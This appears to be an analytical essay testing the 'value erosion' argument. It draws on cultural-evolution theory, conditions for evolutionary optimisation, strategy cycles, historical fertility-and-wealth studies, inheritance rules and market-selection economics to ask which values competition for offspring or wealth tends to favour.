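Liane Gabora objects that fitness means offspring in the next generation and that culture has no generations. Unlike a dead animal, a forgotten fashion can come back. Ramsey and De Block reply that we can measure how common an idea is at two dates. Biologists often use the same method for animals that breed several times in their lives, because their generations overlap and counting by generation would mislead.

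Deciding what to count at each date is harder. Ramsey and De Block imagine a designer who makes a few drawings for a T-shirt. A factory prints many shirts and sells one in twenty. Then a film director wears the shirt, and each of his admirers buys twenty. We could measure the design's success by the number of drawings, shirts printed, shirts sold or people who wear it. Ramsey and De Block count people, each of them once. They compare the shirts to the flowers on a foxglove. A botanist who wants to know whether white foxgloves are gaining on purple ones counts plants, because a plant with more flowers has grown but has not yet reproduced.

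This rule is sensible for anyone who wants to know how many people share a taste, but the factory's owner would rather have one admirer who buys twenty shirts than ten who buy one each. Ramsey and De Block allow for exceptions, such as a study of smoking that might need to count cigarettes, though they regard this as a last resort. Their rule gives the count of adherents a clear meaning, but adherents aren't the right currency for every purpose. By their count, the Bs in the earlier example are nearly extinct after ten generations, although they own more than 99% of the wealth.

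Another objection is that an idea can be catchy without lasting. Ramsey and De Block separate the chance that people adopt an idea when they meet it from the chance that they keep it. Imagine two towns, each with its own new creed, which every nonbeliever hears once a year. In the first town, nine-tenths of those who hear the creed join, but half of all believers, including new ones, give it up by the end of each year. In the second, only a tenth join, but nobody leaves. After one year, believers make up 45% of the first town and 10% of the second. The share in the first town then levels off at about 47%, while the share in the second passes it in the seventh year and keeps growing until nearly everyone believes.

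So fitness cannot just be the chance of being copied, as some writers had assumed. Ramsey and De Block prefer a broad notion that includes an idea's catchiness, its staying power and any effect it has on how many children its holders raise. They leave out deliberate invention, such as designing an idea to be useful, because they want to distinguish what selection achieved from what the designer did.

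Their approach also helps with an old worry about circularity. The biologist David Sloan Wilson remarked that if the opening of Beethoven's Fifth is a powerful idea only because it is common, we have learned nothing. A small trial, run before an idea has spread, could measure how readily people take it up and how long they keep it. A forecast based on that trial could turn out to be false, so it would not be circular. The trial would still not answer Sober's question about why the idea appeals to people.

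### Does competition always maximise something?

The Price equation covers one step at a time, but many versions of the value erosion argument predict where competition will end up, usually with some quantity at its maximum. Hanson's leading colonists travel as fast as they can sustain, and the winners in Bostrom's second scenario do whatever maximises fitness. Biologists used to make similar predictions about animals. The quantities they often expected to be maximised were the number of offspring an individual can expect in its lifetime (R0) and the rate at which a population of its type would grow (r).

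Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, examined when evolution maximises R0 or r. The answer depends on how crowding harms the animals. If crowding cuts everyone's lifetime number of offspring by the same factor, evolution maximises R0. If crowding adds the same risk of death at every age, evolution maximises r.

Suppose early breeders have two young at age one and then die, while late breeders have three young at age two and then die. Late breeders have the higher R0. But in an empty country, early breeders multiply by four in two years and late breeders only by three, so early breeders have the higher r.

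If the country fills up and crowding kills only newborns, a population of early breeders stops growing when half of all newborns die. At that death rate, each late breeder leaves an average of one and a half surviving young, so late breeders increase and eventually take over. If crowding instead kills the same proportion of animals of every age each year, the early-breeding population stops growing when half of all animals die each year. Only a quarter of late breeders then survive the two years before they breed, so each newborn late breeder leaves an average of three-quarters of a successor, and late breeders die out.

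Opposite types win in the two populations, even though both compete for the same thing and we count offspring in both. Something similar could happen to fortunes. An inheritance tax is charged once a generation and a wealth tax is charged every year, so the choice between them might decide whether families that build wealth slowly end up richer than families that turn their money over quickly.

In *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) asked when evolution maximises any quantity. They wrote a type's fitness as ρ(X, E), the long-run growth rate that a small group of type X would have in environment E. The environment includes everything outside the individual that affects how it lives and breeds, including rivals, so a successful type changes the environment for later types. They proved that evolution maximises some quantity if and only if there are two functions,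 ψ and φ, such that ρ(X, E) always has the same sign as ψ(X) + φ(E).

Each type must have a single score, ψ, and each environment a single level of favourability, φ, such that a type grows if the two add up to more than zero and shrinks if they add up to less. Once a type has filled its environment it stops growing, so its score and the environment's level add up to zero. A newcomer can then grow only if its score is higher than the established type's. Each takeover therefore raises ψ, and in the long run competition maximises it.

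If birds live on one kind of seed, a single number, how plentiful the seed is, might be enough to describe their environment. Each type of bird needs seed to be plentiful enough to keep its numbers steady. The type that can manage with the scarcest supply will eat the seed down to a level at which the others starve, so evolution maximises the ability to live on scarce seed. But if there are two kinds of seed, or a hawk that catches some types more easily than others, a single number may no longer be enough to describe the environment, and there may be nothing that evolution maximises.

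The conditions for maximising r or R0 in particular are stricter. For r, a type's growth rate in any environment has to rise with its growth rate in one fixed reference environment, so the types must rank in the same order in every environment. Metz and colleagues informally asked biologists about these limits and found that few experimentalists, and not many theorists, had a clear idea of them. They suspected that researchers get more credit for a positive prediction than for a list of cases where it fails. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) conclude from this and related work that evolution rarely optimises.

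Hanson's race for the stars probably satisfies a condition of this kind, with speed as the score. Competition among firms, churches or governments seems less likely to, because their success depends on laws, prices, allies, technology and one another's plans, which probably can't all be reduced to one number. A forecast that such competition must end with maximum output, or with the largest possible number of descendants, needs an argument that they can.

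### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Cycles are the clearest cases in which competition maximises nothing. Male side-blotched lizards come in three kinds, with different throat colours and different ways of finding mates. Orange-throated males are aggressive and take territory from blue-throated ones. Yellow-throated males sneak in and mate with females that the orange males cannot watch. Blue males guard their mates closely, which works against the yellow ones. Ramsey and De Block use the lizards to show that fitness in biology need not be transitive. Yellow beats orange and orange beats blue, but it doesn't follow that yellow beats blue.

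Human strategies could form the same pattern. Raiders beat traders, who have goods to steal and no walls. Fortress-builders beat raiders, who find nothing to seize and still have an army to feed. Traders beat fortress-builders, because walls are a waste of money when there are no raiders. Wealth is the currency in every contest, and each contest has a clear winner, but no fixed score could rise each time one strategy replaced another. Fortress-builders would have to score higher than raiders, raiders higher than traders, and traders higher than fortress-builders, which is impossible.

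A visitor who arrived while the raiders were gaining might report that competition was eroding peaceful values, and one who came a few centuries later, as the walls were coming down, might report the opposite. Both would have measured the trend correctly but would be wrong to extend it indefinitely. The cycle continues only if every strategy survives its bad periods. If the raiders killed the last trader, the fortress-builders would beat the raiders and nobody would be left to beat the fortress-builders.

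Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson thought that a related problem might make cultural fitness meaningless. In their example, one idea can coexist indefinitely with either of two others, which suggests that all three are equally fit. But when the other two compete, one drives the other out. Ramsey and De Block answer that forests could behave the same way. Where storms and fires open enough gaps, Douglas fir might coexist with hemlock or with spruce, but a forest of only hemlock and spruce could end up entirely one or the other. They conclude that we should compare fitness only within a given set of competitors under given conditions.

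That reply preserves the concept of fitness but limits its use for prediction. Evidence that honesty has lost ground to one kind of dishonesty in one kind of market does not yet show how honesty would do against other rivals. The longer the forecast period, the less likely the rivals and conditions are to stay the same.

Carlsmith said that competitiveness has no single metric when answering a question about "locusts", his name for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. The questioner wondered whether locusts would need to be intelligent, since a mindless blight might spread just as well. Carlsmith thought a blight might be a local maximum, able to beat every strategy similar to itself, but added that even this idea is complicated if competitiveness is not a coherent hierarchy. Earlier in the talk he had set aside contests of pure luck, such as the card game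 War, because nobody can rank the players. The two remarks are compatible because players can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Skill decides each match, so the competition is real, but the players still cannot be ranked from best to worst.

Carlsmith's example of the shark and the gorilla involves a change of place instead of a loop. Metz and colleagues count rivals as part of the environment, just as water is, so the difference is small on their account. In both cases the competitors' ranking changes with their surroundings, so one number for each competitor cannot represent it.

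The value erosion argument can work without a quantity that competition maximizes, provided that it compares only people who are alike except for the value in question. Those without the value must do better in every environment they are likely to meet. Suppose some raiders, some traders and some fortress-builders burn a tenth of their harvest every year to honour the dead. Whichever strategy is most successful, the burners are a little poorer than people who follow the same strategy and burn nothing, so their share of each group's wealth keeps falling while the groups themselves rise and fall. But the burning might make their neighbours trust them and trade with them on better terms. They could then gain more wealth than they lose by burning grain, and the practice would spread.

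## Do more children and more wealth go together?

The example of types A and B assumed that people with many heirs end up with less wealth. If real families don't face that trade-off, a value that wins by number of offspring will also win by wealth. In some societies, richer people have had more children. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes about 15,000 English men's wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the richest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. Poor families probably lost more of their children, and rich men probably found wives more easily. After the Industrial Revolution, the relationship generally turned negative across the world. According to *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*, anthropologists have often found that richer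 people have more children in small-scale and subsistence societies, but many studies, especially of societies that depend on markets, show no link or a negative one.

These correlations mix two questions, whether wealth leads people to have more children and whether having more children leaves less wealth for each of them. The answer to both can be yes. Among the Kipsigis of rural Kenya, men pay bridewealth for each wife, and wealth and reproductive success are strongly correlated. Yet according to UC Davis' *For money or love*, parents there seem to limit their families so that they can endow their sons well. Wealthier households therefore tend to have more children, even though parents in each household still trade off the number of children against the wealth each child receives.

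### A Swedish cohort and its descendants

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) followed this trade-off across several generations in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They began with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and found out how many children their parents had. They then used Swedish registers to trace the cohort's biological descendants born up to the end of 2009. They measured social position by school marks, university entry and family income, and reproductive success by survival to 16, marriage before 40 and number of children.

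The table compares the descendants of parents who had seven or more children with those of parents who had one or two. The differences are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people vary, and a minus sign means the descendants of large families scored lower. The comparison holds constant the parents' social class, the mother's age and several other facts about the birth.

| Generation, counted from the parents | School marks | University entry | Family income | Number of children |
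|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | −0.33 | −0.96 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| Grandchildren | no data | −0.37 | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Great-grandchildren | −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.04 | +0.29 |

Coming from a small family helped most with education. Before any adjustment, 14.8% of children from the smallest families entered university, compared with 4.0% of those from the largest. The advantage was greater when the parents had a high social position. It faded over time, and by the great-grandchildren's generation the difference in income was too small to distinguish from zero.

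The children of large families had about as many children as the children of small families did (the +0.05 is also indistinguishable from zero), so large families still had more descendants in later generations. Multiplying the group averages gives about six great-grandchildren for a couple with two children and about twenty-one for a couple with seven. The figure of +0.29 for the great-grandchildren's own children is less reliable, because many of the great-grandchildren were still young in 2009 and the descendants of large families may just have started having children earlier.

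Goodman and colleagues also estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness. For every living descendant, they took the number of further children that someone of the same age, sex and family size could expect, multiplied it by the fraction of genes the descendant shared with the cohort member, and added up the results. The total rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children the cohort member had (correlation 0.84). It didn't level off even at the high end, where it should have fallen if moderate families did best in the long run.

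Goodman and colleagues conclude that biological and socioeconomic success are in conflict in modern societies. Their data support this, but the conflict is between the number of descendants and the average position of each one. As with types A and B, resource share depends on the total. Seven children from one family would have a lower total income than two from another only if they earned, on average, less than two-sevenths as much each. A gap of 0.21 standard deviations is far too small for that in a country with incomes as equal as Sweden's, so the large families probably gained in total income as well as in number.

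The Swedish study measured income rather than wealth, but a Norwegian register study did measure wealth. The Max Planck Society's *Family as a wealth factor* reports that people who became parents and grandparents late tended to accumulate the most wealth, and that families with four living generations saw the smallest increase. These findings concern when people have children more than how many they have, and people who wait may differ in ways that would have made them richer anyway.

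### Can a small family pay off later?

A biologist might object that counting children measures reproductive success too early. In *For Love or Money* (1995), the anthropologist Alan Rogers asks which reproductive strategies natural selection favours when parents can leave wealth to their children. A parent can't maximise both the number of children and the wealth of each. Rogers argues that fitness shouldn't be equated with the number of children, because parents with many children may end up with fewer descendants than parents whose children are fewer but richer. On this view, wealth can be turned into offspring later, so people who seem to be choosing money over family may only be postponing the family by a generation or two.

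Suppose a parent has n children and leaves each of them wealth w. Let v(w) be the number of descendants that a child with wealth w can expect at some distant date. The parent can then expect n × v(w) descendants at that date. Having two children instead of four raises this number only if the extra wealth per child more than doubles v.

In the Swedish data v barely rises. Cohort members from small families averaged 1.65 children each, the same as those from families of seven or more. Higher social class at birth did make a difference in the first generation. Children of professionals and other higher non-manual workers had 1.85 children on average, against 1.62 for children of unskilled manual workers, and the gap was wider among men. But that is an increase of only 14%, and parents who halve their number of children need an increase of 100% to have as many descendants. The class difference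 had disappeared by the next generation. If this is typical of modern societies, parents who have few children in order to make them rich end up with fewer descendants.

James Boone and Karen Kessler, in *More Status or More Children?* (1999), proposed another way that having fewer children could leave a family with more descendants in the long run. Status may matter little for survival in ordinary years but a great deal in a famine or an epidemic, when high-ranking families get food and shelter first. Parents who spend their resources on rank instead of on more children in effect insure their line against such disasters. They should usually have fewer descendants than their neighbours, but more after a disaster.

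Suppose two lines start with 100 people each. The first has large families and grows by 20% a generation, while the second invests in status and grows by 10%. After ten generations the first has 619 people and the second 259. Then a famine kills 80% of the first line and 40% of the second, leaving 124 and 156, so the second line is now larger. But the result depends on how often famines come. If this one had come after fifteen generations, the survivors would have numbered 308 and 251, and the first line would still have been larger.

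Goodman and colleagues count Boone and Kessler's model among those that their results contradict. That seems too strong. Sweden had no famine in the period and fought in neither world war. About 99% of the cohort's children and grandchildren lived to 16, whatever their ancestors' class, so higher status could hardly have improved their survival. Small families had fewer descendants, but no catastrophe occurred in which their status could have protected them. The data are strong evidence against the idea that small families eventually leave more descendants in ordinary times, but weak evidence about periods long enough to include a catastrophe.

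Orlov, Rovenskaya and colleagues (2020) revisited the insurance idea with their own model in *Modeling Social Status and Fertility Decisions Under Differential Mortality*. A model can show that the strategy might work, but whether it worked depends on how often disasters came and how much better high-status people survived them.

Evidence on family lines that died out counts somewhat against the insurance theory. Kolk and Skirbekk (2022) studied 5,850 people born between 1885 and 1899 in the Skellefteå region of northern Sweden. By 2007, 48% of them had no living great-grandchildren. *Fading family lines*, an earlier version of the study, reports that people in both high-status and low-status occupations more often left no descendants. If high status protected a line from extinction, we would expect people in high-status occupations to have left descendants more often. Nearly all the lines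 that reached the third generation also reached the fourth, so lines that died out usually did so early, and having several children was the main protection against this. But this region had no great famine in those years either, so a defender of the insurance theory could give the same answer as before.

### Splitting an estate or keeping it whole

An extra child who works for a living adds an income to the family but no land, so in families that live on property, inheritance rules have a large effect on who ends up with what.

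Suppose a landowner has 1,000 hectares. Anyone with at least 20 hectares raises four children, and anyone with less raises one. The example ignores marriage, and the family neither buys nor sells land. Under one inheritance rule, the children share the land equally. Under the other, one child inherits everything.

| Generation | Equal shares: descendants | Equal shares: hectares each | Single heir: descendants | Single heir: hectares held by the heir |
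|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 62.5 | 7 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 64 | 15.6 | 10 | 1,000 |

If the estate is divided equally in each generation, there are 64 descendants after three generations. None of them has enough land to raise a large family, so the number stays at 64. With a single heir, the family adds only three people a generation and takes 21 generations to reach 64. But one member still owns all 1,000 hectares, 64 times as much land as each descendant has under equal division.

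The family as a whole owns 1,000 hectares in every row of the table under both rules, so dividing an estate doesn't by itself reduce the family's share of resources. If wealth W grows by a factor of g each generation and each parent has n heirs, then after t generations each heir has W × (g/n)^t under equal division, while a single heir has W × g^t. The family's total is W × g^t either way. Equal heirs can each match their parents' wealth only if g is at least n, so with four children the estate must quadruple in a generation. The two rules therefore rank equally on family wealth, but the single-heir rule ranks far higher on the wealth of the richest individual.

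The totals match only if small holdings grow as fast as large ones. They may grow more slowly, for instance if a small farm can't afford a plough team, or if every heir has to keep up a house before saving anything. Raising children also costs money, which can lower the family's total under either rule. If each child costs 5% of the estate and what remains doubles every generation, the estate grows by a factor of 1.8 with two children and 1.4 with six. Here more children mean less wealth for the whole line, as they did for type A.

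The gain in numbers from equal division also depends on the example's assumption that owning 250 hectares lets someone raise as many children as owning 1,000. In the earlier formula, equal division gives n × v(W/n), while the single heir gives v(W) plus whatever the landless children manage. Equal division produces more descendants when extra wealth adds fewer and fewer children. Where one very rich man could have dozens of children by many women, leaving everything to a single son might produce more. Where wealth has almost no effect on family size, the inheritance rule affects who is rich but hardly changes the number of descendants. Twentieth-century Sweden looks more like this last case.

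Evidence that siblings compete for property is harder to find. *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* compares people who had different relatives alive when they were 15. Those with a living maternal grandmother at that age tended to have more children later in life. The results for siblings may indicate competition, but it could equally have been over possible spouses or other resources as over an inheritance.

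### Rich families and their ordinary grandchildren

Recent studies of large fortunes can seem to disagree about how long wealth lasts. *The Gilded Age and Beyond* (Kalsi and Ward, 2025) tracks tens of millions of Americans using various proxies for wealth. Most extremely wealthy people dropped out of the top group within their own lifetimes, and over 90% of the grandchildren of men in the richest 1% did not reach the top 1% themselves. *Where Wealth Comes From* (Tisch, 2025) finds that some of the largest fortunes in Germany still belong to families that were in the economic elite over a century ago, despite two world wars and several changes of regime.

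Both can be true, partly because everyone has two grandfathers. If the rich married at random and had families of average size, about 2% of people would have a grandfather in the richest 1%, and at most half of those people could be in the richest 1% themselves. So even if fortunes lasted as well as possible, at least half of these grandchildren would fall outside the richest 1%, and larger families would raise that share. Kalsi and Ward also find that having a rich grandparent steeply raises the chance of reaching the top. Tisch traces today's fortunes back, which selects the family lines that kept their money. A family can stay on the list of the very rich for a century while most of the founder's descendants live on salaries.

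To measure both how many descendants a person had and how wealthy or high-status they became, researchers have to start with that person and trace the family forwards. Kolk and Hällsten (2017), in *Demographic and Educational Success of Lineages in Northern Sweden*, judge whole lineages by the number of descendants and their social position. Dalman, Engzell and colleagues (2025), in *Today's Traces of the Highly (Dis)Advantaged in 1880*, apply this approach to people living in 1880, some of whom had more descendants and some of whom had more successful ones. This design can detect a lineage that becomes large and poor as easily as one that becomes small and rich. Researchers who started from a list of today's billionaires would miss the large, poor lineages and might take the small, rich ones as the general rule.

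When the descendants of rich people are rich, inherited money may not be the reason. *Persistence of Wealth Shocks* (2025) asks whether £100,000 given to a randomly chosen Briton in 1834 would have left that person's descendants richer than average 190 years later, or would have disappeared quickly. Families also pass on education, connections and temperament, which can keep descendants rich after the original fortune has gone. Up to a point, a parent can give these to a fourth child without taking them from the other three. If they matter more than the money, dividing an estate among many children hurts each heir less than the table of hectares suggests.

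## Which values does competition for wealth favour?

An extra heir need not change a family's total wealth, so the families whose share of resources grows may differ from the rest mainly in how they handle money. Economists have studied this for about a century with models in which people save, invest and trade for a very long time. The economists then look at who owns the economy at the end and what those owners wanted.

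### Patience

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, conjectured in 1928 that a society whose members discount the future at different rates would eventually split into two classes. The most patient would have everything they could want, and the others would live at subsistence. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, usually written β, which is the value of enjoyment next year relative to the same enjoyment now. A household with a β of 0.96 values a dinner next year at 96% of the same dinner tonight.

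Robert Becker proved a version of the conjecture in 1980. In his model, households earn wages and can save, but they can't borrow against future wages. In the long run, the interest rate settles where the most patient household is just willing to keep its wealth constant. If that household's β is 0.96, the rate is 1/0.96 − 1, or about 4.2%. A household with a β of 0.95 would need about 5.3% to keep its savings constant, so it spends them down and then lives on its wage. The most patient households end up with all the capital, however small the difference in patience.

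Suppose two households have logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their satisfaction. The survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows that such a household spends the fraction 1 − β of its wealth each year, where β is its discount factor, and invests the rest. A household with a discount factor of 0.96 therefore spends 4% a year, and one with a discount factor of 0.95 spends 5%. If they earn the same return, the ratio of the less patient household's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.95/0.96, or 0.9896, each year. The ratio halves every ln 2 / ln(0.96/0.95) years, which is about 66 years.

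If the two households start with equal wealth, the less patient one owns a third of the total after 66 years, a fifth after 132 and about half of one per cent after 500. At first it spends a quarter more than the more patient household, whose spending takes about 21 years to catch up.

The return cancels out of this calculation, so the 66 years would be the same at 3% or 30%. But the return determines which of Bostrom's two senses of "outcompeted" applies. At a 10% return, the less patient household's wealth grows by 4.5% a year while its share shrinks. If total wealth is constant, the household is heading for extinction.

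Becker's impatient households always keep their wages because they are not allowed to borrow. If they were, they could borrow against their future wages to consume more today, and eventually owe everything they earn to their creditors.

### Accurate beliefs

Patience does not protect the wealth of a household that keeps betting on the wrong outcomes. Suppose that each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, and that two traders with logarithmic utility and the same β buy tickets that pay out in one kind of year. One trader knows the odds, and the other thinks that 60% of years are wet. Each divides her stake in proportion to the probabilities she believes. The mistaken trader's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after a wet year and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after a dry year. After one year of each, her relative wealth is 0.96 times what it was, so on average it halves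 about every 34 years.

Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

s = log β − I, where I = Σ p × log(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of each outcome, q is the probability that the household assigns to it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. I is zero if the household's beliefs are right and grows as they become less accurate. Only households with the highest index can survive, and the consumption of all others eventually falls to zero.

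The index measures patience and errors in belief on the same scale. A discount factor of 0.96 rather than 0.95 raises a household's index by about 0.0105. Putting the chance of an event at 60% when it is really 50% lowers the index by about 0.0204, so a patient household with that belief loses to a less patient one that knows the odds. If the patient household puts the chance at 55%, its index falls by only 0.005 and it wins. The two households are level when the patient one puts the chance at about 57%.

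This result requires a limit on total resources and complete markets, in which people can buy or sell a claim on any possible event at any future date. In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni proved that in such an economy, if traders have equal discount factors and some of them have correct expectations, then all the survivors have correct expectations. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to every allocation in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

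In complete markets, attitudes to risk affect how quickly one person comes to consume almost everything, but not which person it is. Two people trade until the ratio between the satisfaction each gets from an extra unit of consumption, adjusted for patience and believed probability, is the same at every date and in every possible future. If one of them discounts the future more steeply, her satisfaction from an extra unit has to keep rising relative to the other's to keep that ratio constant. The other person can't consume more than the whole economy produces, so his satisfaction from an extra unit can't fall towards zero. Hers must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if her consumption falls to almost nothing.

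A taste for risk does matter when people follow fixed rules for saving and investing. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) describe their 1992 model, in which a trader who saves at the highest rate and bets in proportion to the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth. This way of betting, which gamblers call the Kelly rule, maximises the average growth rate of wealth. In this model, rational investors who are more cautious or more daring than the rule can lose everything to people whose behaviour no rational preferences would explain.

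The Kelly rule shows that even "wealth" doesn't precisely specify a quantity to maximize. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a correct bet pays double. Someone who stakes everything on heads each time multiplies her expected wealth by 1.2 a round. A Kelly bettor, who puts 60% of her money on heads and 40% on tails, multiplies hers by only 1.04. But a single tail ruins the first gambler. If a million people bet as she does, about 37 are left after 20 rounds, each with over a million times her starting stake. Together, those 37 are far richer than a million Kelly bettors. After 40 rounds, almost certainly nobody is left.

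Some economists used a similar argument to claim that reckless investors would survive as a group even though each one is likely to fail. Blume and Easley reply that this conclusion depends on taking the number of investors to infinity before letting time pass. With any finite number of investors and enough time, the reckless ones end up with practically nothing. Blume and Easley are right about the very long run, but a given competition might last only 20 rounds.

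Few investors know the true probabilities from the start, and many now use software to learn them. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) asked which learning methods survive when they compete. They measure a method's regret, which is how much less the logarithm of wealth grows than it would have under the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. An investor survives only if her regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. If one program's regret is log T after T rounds and another's is 2 log T, both soon make very small mistakes per round. Yet the second program has only 1/T as much wealth as the first, which is 1% after 100 rounds and 0.01% after 10,000.

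A Bayesian learner, who starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts weight towards those that predict well, does better than such programs if the truth is on her list but loses to any of them if it isn't. This matters for people whose values come with beliefs about the world. A believer who at first gives the truth a 1% chance, and updates correctly, never falls below 1% of the wealth of an otherwise identical investor who knew the truth from the start. If her creed rules out the truth, she keeps losing for as long as she bets on the creed, though she could avoid this by letting an adviser with no such creed invest for her.

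### Growth and the appetite for more

If total resources grow without limit, tastes come back in. Economists use a number, γ, for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. When her consumption doubles, an extra unit is worth half as much to her if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. The usual name for γ is relative risk aversion, but Blume and Easley point out that this is misleading here, because γ would matter just as much in an economy with no risk at all. With g for the economy's growth rate, their index becomes:

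s = log β − I + (1 − γ) × g

In a growing economy, a household with a high γ expects to be rich later and to gain little from extra consumption then, so it prefers to consume more now. Suppose one household has a β of 0.96 and a γ of 2, another has a β of 0.95 and a γ of 1, and both have correct beliefs. Without growth, the first household wins because it is more patient. At 2% growth, its index is −0.061 and the second household's is −0.051, so the second eventually owns nearly everything despite being less patient. The ranking changes at just over 1% growth.

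A growing economy favours people whose desire for more wealth hardly weakens as they get richer. A family that wants a good house, a garden and time with its friends may be very patient and still grow poorer relative to a family that values each new million nearly as much as the last.

Envy can have the same effect as appetite. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) models people who judge their consumption against a standard of living that rises with everyone else's. If they care enough about keeping up, the ranking by γ reverses and the household with the highest γ survives. Among people who share a γ above 1, those who care more about keeping up outlast those who care less, because they expect their neighbours to be rich in future and save so as not to look poor beside them.

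*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) analyses a growing economy of this type, with the sign of the index reversed so that the lowest one wins. If investors share the same preferences, those with false beliefs can't survive in the limit. But if preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and badly wrong can come to dominate the market. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) proves that accurate forecasters win whenever total resources or γ has an upper limit. If γ instead keeps rising as people get richer, investors with inferior forecasts can keep their share, because a large disagreement then produces only a small difference in consumption.

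Yan also found that selection was "excessively slow" when the model was fitted to realistic numbers. A formula in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (Majumdar, 2026) gives an idea of the speed. If an investor's forecast of growth is always wrong by d, her consumption relative to an accurate investor's eventually shrinks at an average rate of d²/(2γσ²) a year, where σ is the size of the economy's random yearly swings. If the swings are 3% and the error is half a percentage point, her relative consumption halves about every 50 years when both investors have a γ of 1, and about every 250 years when both have a γ of 5.

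Differences in appetite also change shares of wealth slowly, unless growth is fast. Suppose two households are equally patient, but one has a γ of 1 and the other a γ of 1.1. Once the first owns most of the economy, the second's share halves with every eleven doublings of the economy. That takes about 385 years at 2% growth, but would take 22 years if the economy doubled every two years. The second household still becomes about a thousand times richer over that period.

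These speeds affect how strong a conclusion the value erosion argument can support when success is measured by wealth. In theory, even a small handicap can remove a value, given enough time. But a family whose attachment to its village slightly slows the growth of its wealth could remain one of the richest in the country for centuries, and during that time wars, taxes and foolish heirs might affect its fortune more than the attachment does.

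### When a false belief pays

Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody can buy a claim that pays out only if a particular teenager becomes a good surgeon. When some bets are impossible, people with accurate beliefs may have no way to profit from other people's mistakes.

Blume and Easley describe a single asset that doubles in value each period. One trader knows this, while another, who is equally patient, thinks it will triple. Both have a γ of one half, and people with a γ this low save more when they expect a higher return. The accurate trader therefore saves a quarter of her wealth each period, and the optimist saves three-eighths. The accurate trader starts with half of their combined wealth, but has 40% after one period, 16% after four and 2.5% after nine. Her share shrinks even though her saving rate is the best choice given what she wants.

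If the two could bet directly on the asset's return, she would eventually win all the optimist's money. And with a γ above 1, the optimist would have saved less, expecting to get rich easily later. A false belief therefore helps its holders gain wealth if it makes them save more and nobody can bet against it. Under these conditions, a creed that promises a great reward for thrift could spread through its followers' wealth, whether or not the reward arrives.

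Patient traders can also be driven out when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley report an example by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay in which the only assets are money and one risky investment. In that example, a patient trader with correct beliefs is driven out of the market.

### Firms that pay their owners too well

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that selection among firms would favour those that act as if they were maximising profit. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), Dutta and Radner concluded the opposite for firms with uncertain earnings.

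In this model, profit is the expected total of all payments to investors, with later payments counting for less. A firm fails when it runs out of capital. Each extra pound it keeps helps protect it against a run of losses, but earns less than the pound before, because returns decline with size. Beyond some level of capital, investors would rather have the money. A firm that maximises profit therefore pays out everything above that level, and a long enough run of losses eventually uses up what it has kept, so it is certain to fail in finite time. Firms that pay out less, for instance at a steady rate below their average earnings, have some chance of lasting forever.

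Suppose a firm gains one unit of capital in 60% of years and loses one in the other 40%. If it starts with five units and pays out anything above five, it lasts about 74 years on average and always fails eventually. If it keeps everything, it has an 87% chance of never failing. A firm that keeps everything never pays its owners anything, but Dutta and Radner argue that investors will fund a firm that is less than ideal for them as long as it offers the going market return. If new firms vary enough in how they behave, after a long time nearly all the survivors will be firms that did not maximise profit.

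Although the firm fails, its generosity towards shareholders may have been a great success measured by the owners' wealth. They received payments for 74 years and may have invested the money in other firms. The result matters most for values that belong to the firm itself, such as a craft tradition or a charter that promises work for the town, because these end with the firm.

It also applies to organisations without shareholders. The founder's foundation for rural schools could pay out every pound above a fixed endowment, and each year's pupils would benefit, but a bad enough decade on the stock market would eventually close it. To still be promoting rural schools in three hundred years, it would have to refuse some good applications now.

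### What the wealth is for

Present consumption reduces wealth in all these models, and so does giving to someone who spends the money. A household that spends 5% of its wealth each year on yachts fares the same as one that spends 5% on famine relief. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also expects selection to favour patience, but this doesn't mean that selfish people win, because a selfish person and an altruist who both reinvest everything do equally well.

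A gift reduces a group's share of wealth only if it goes to someone outside the group. When a devout family helps another family of the same faith start a business, its own share falls, but the combined share held by members of the faith may not. That combined share may even rise if the second family has better opportunities.

At ordinary rates of return, giving away a small share of investment income reduces a family's relative wealth slowly. If one family gives away a tenth of its investment income, another gives nothing, and both reinvest the rest, then at a 5% return the generous family's wealth grows by 4.5% a year and halves relative to the other's in about 145 years. At a 50% return, it grows by 45% a year and halves relative to the other's in about 20 years, because a tenth of income is then a much larger fraction of the fortune.

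The models leave out what people ultimately want wealth for. Each household consumes a single good, and the equations would be the same if that good stood for cathedrals, scientific research or statues of the family's ancestors. Two households with the same β, γ and beliefs keep the same relative wealth forever, even if one plans to end poverty and the other plans to build statues. Competition for wealth therefore acts directly on the timing of spending, beliefs and the appetite for more, and it affects people's purposes only to the extent that those purposes correlate with these traits.

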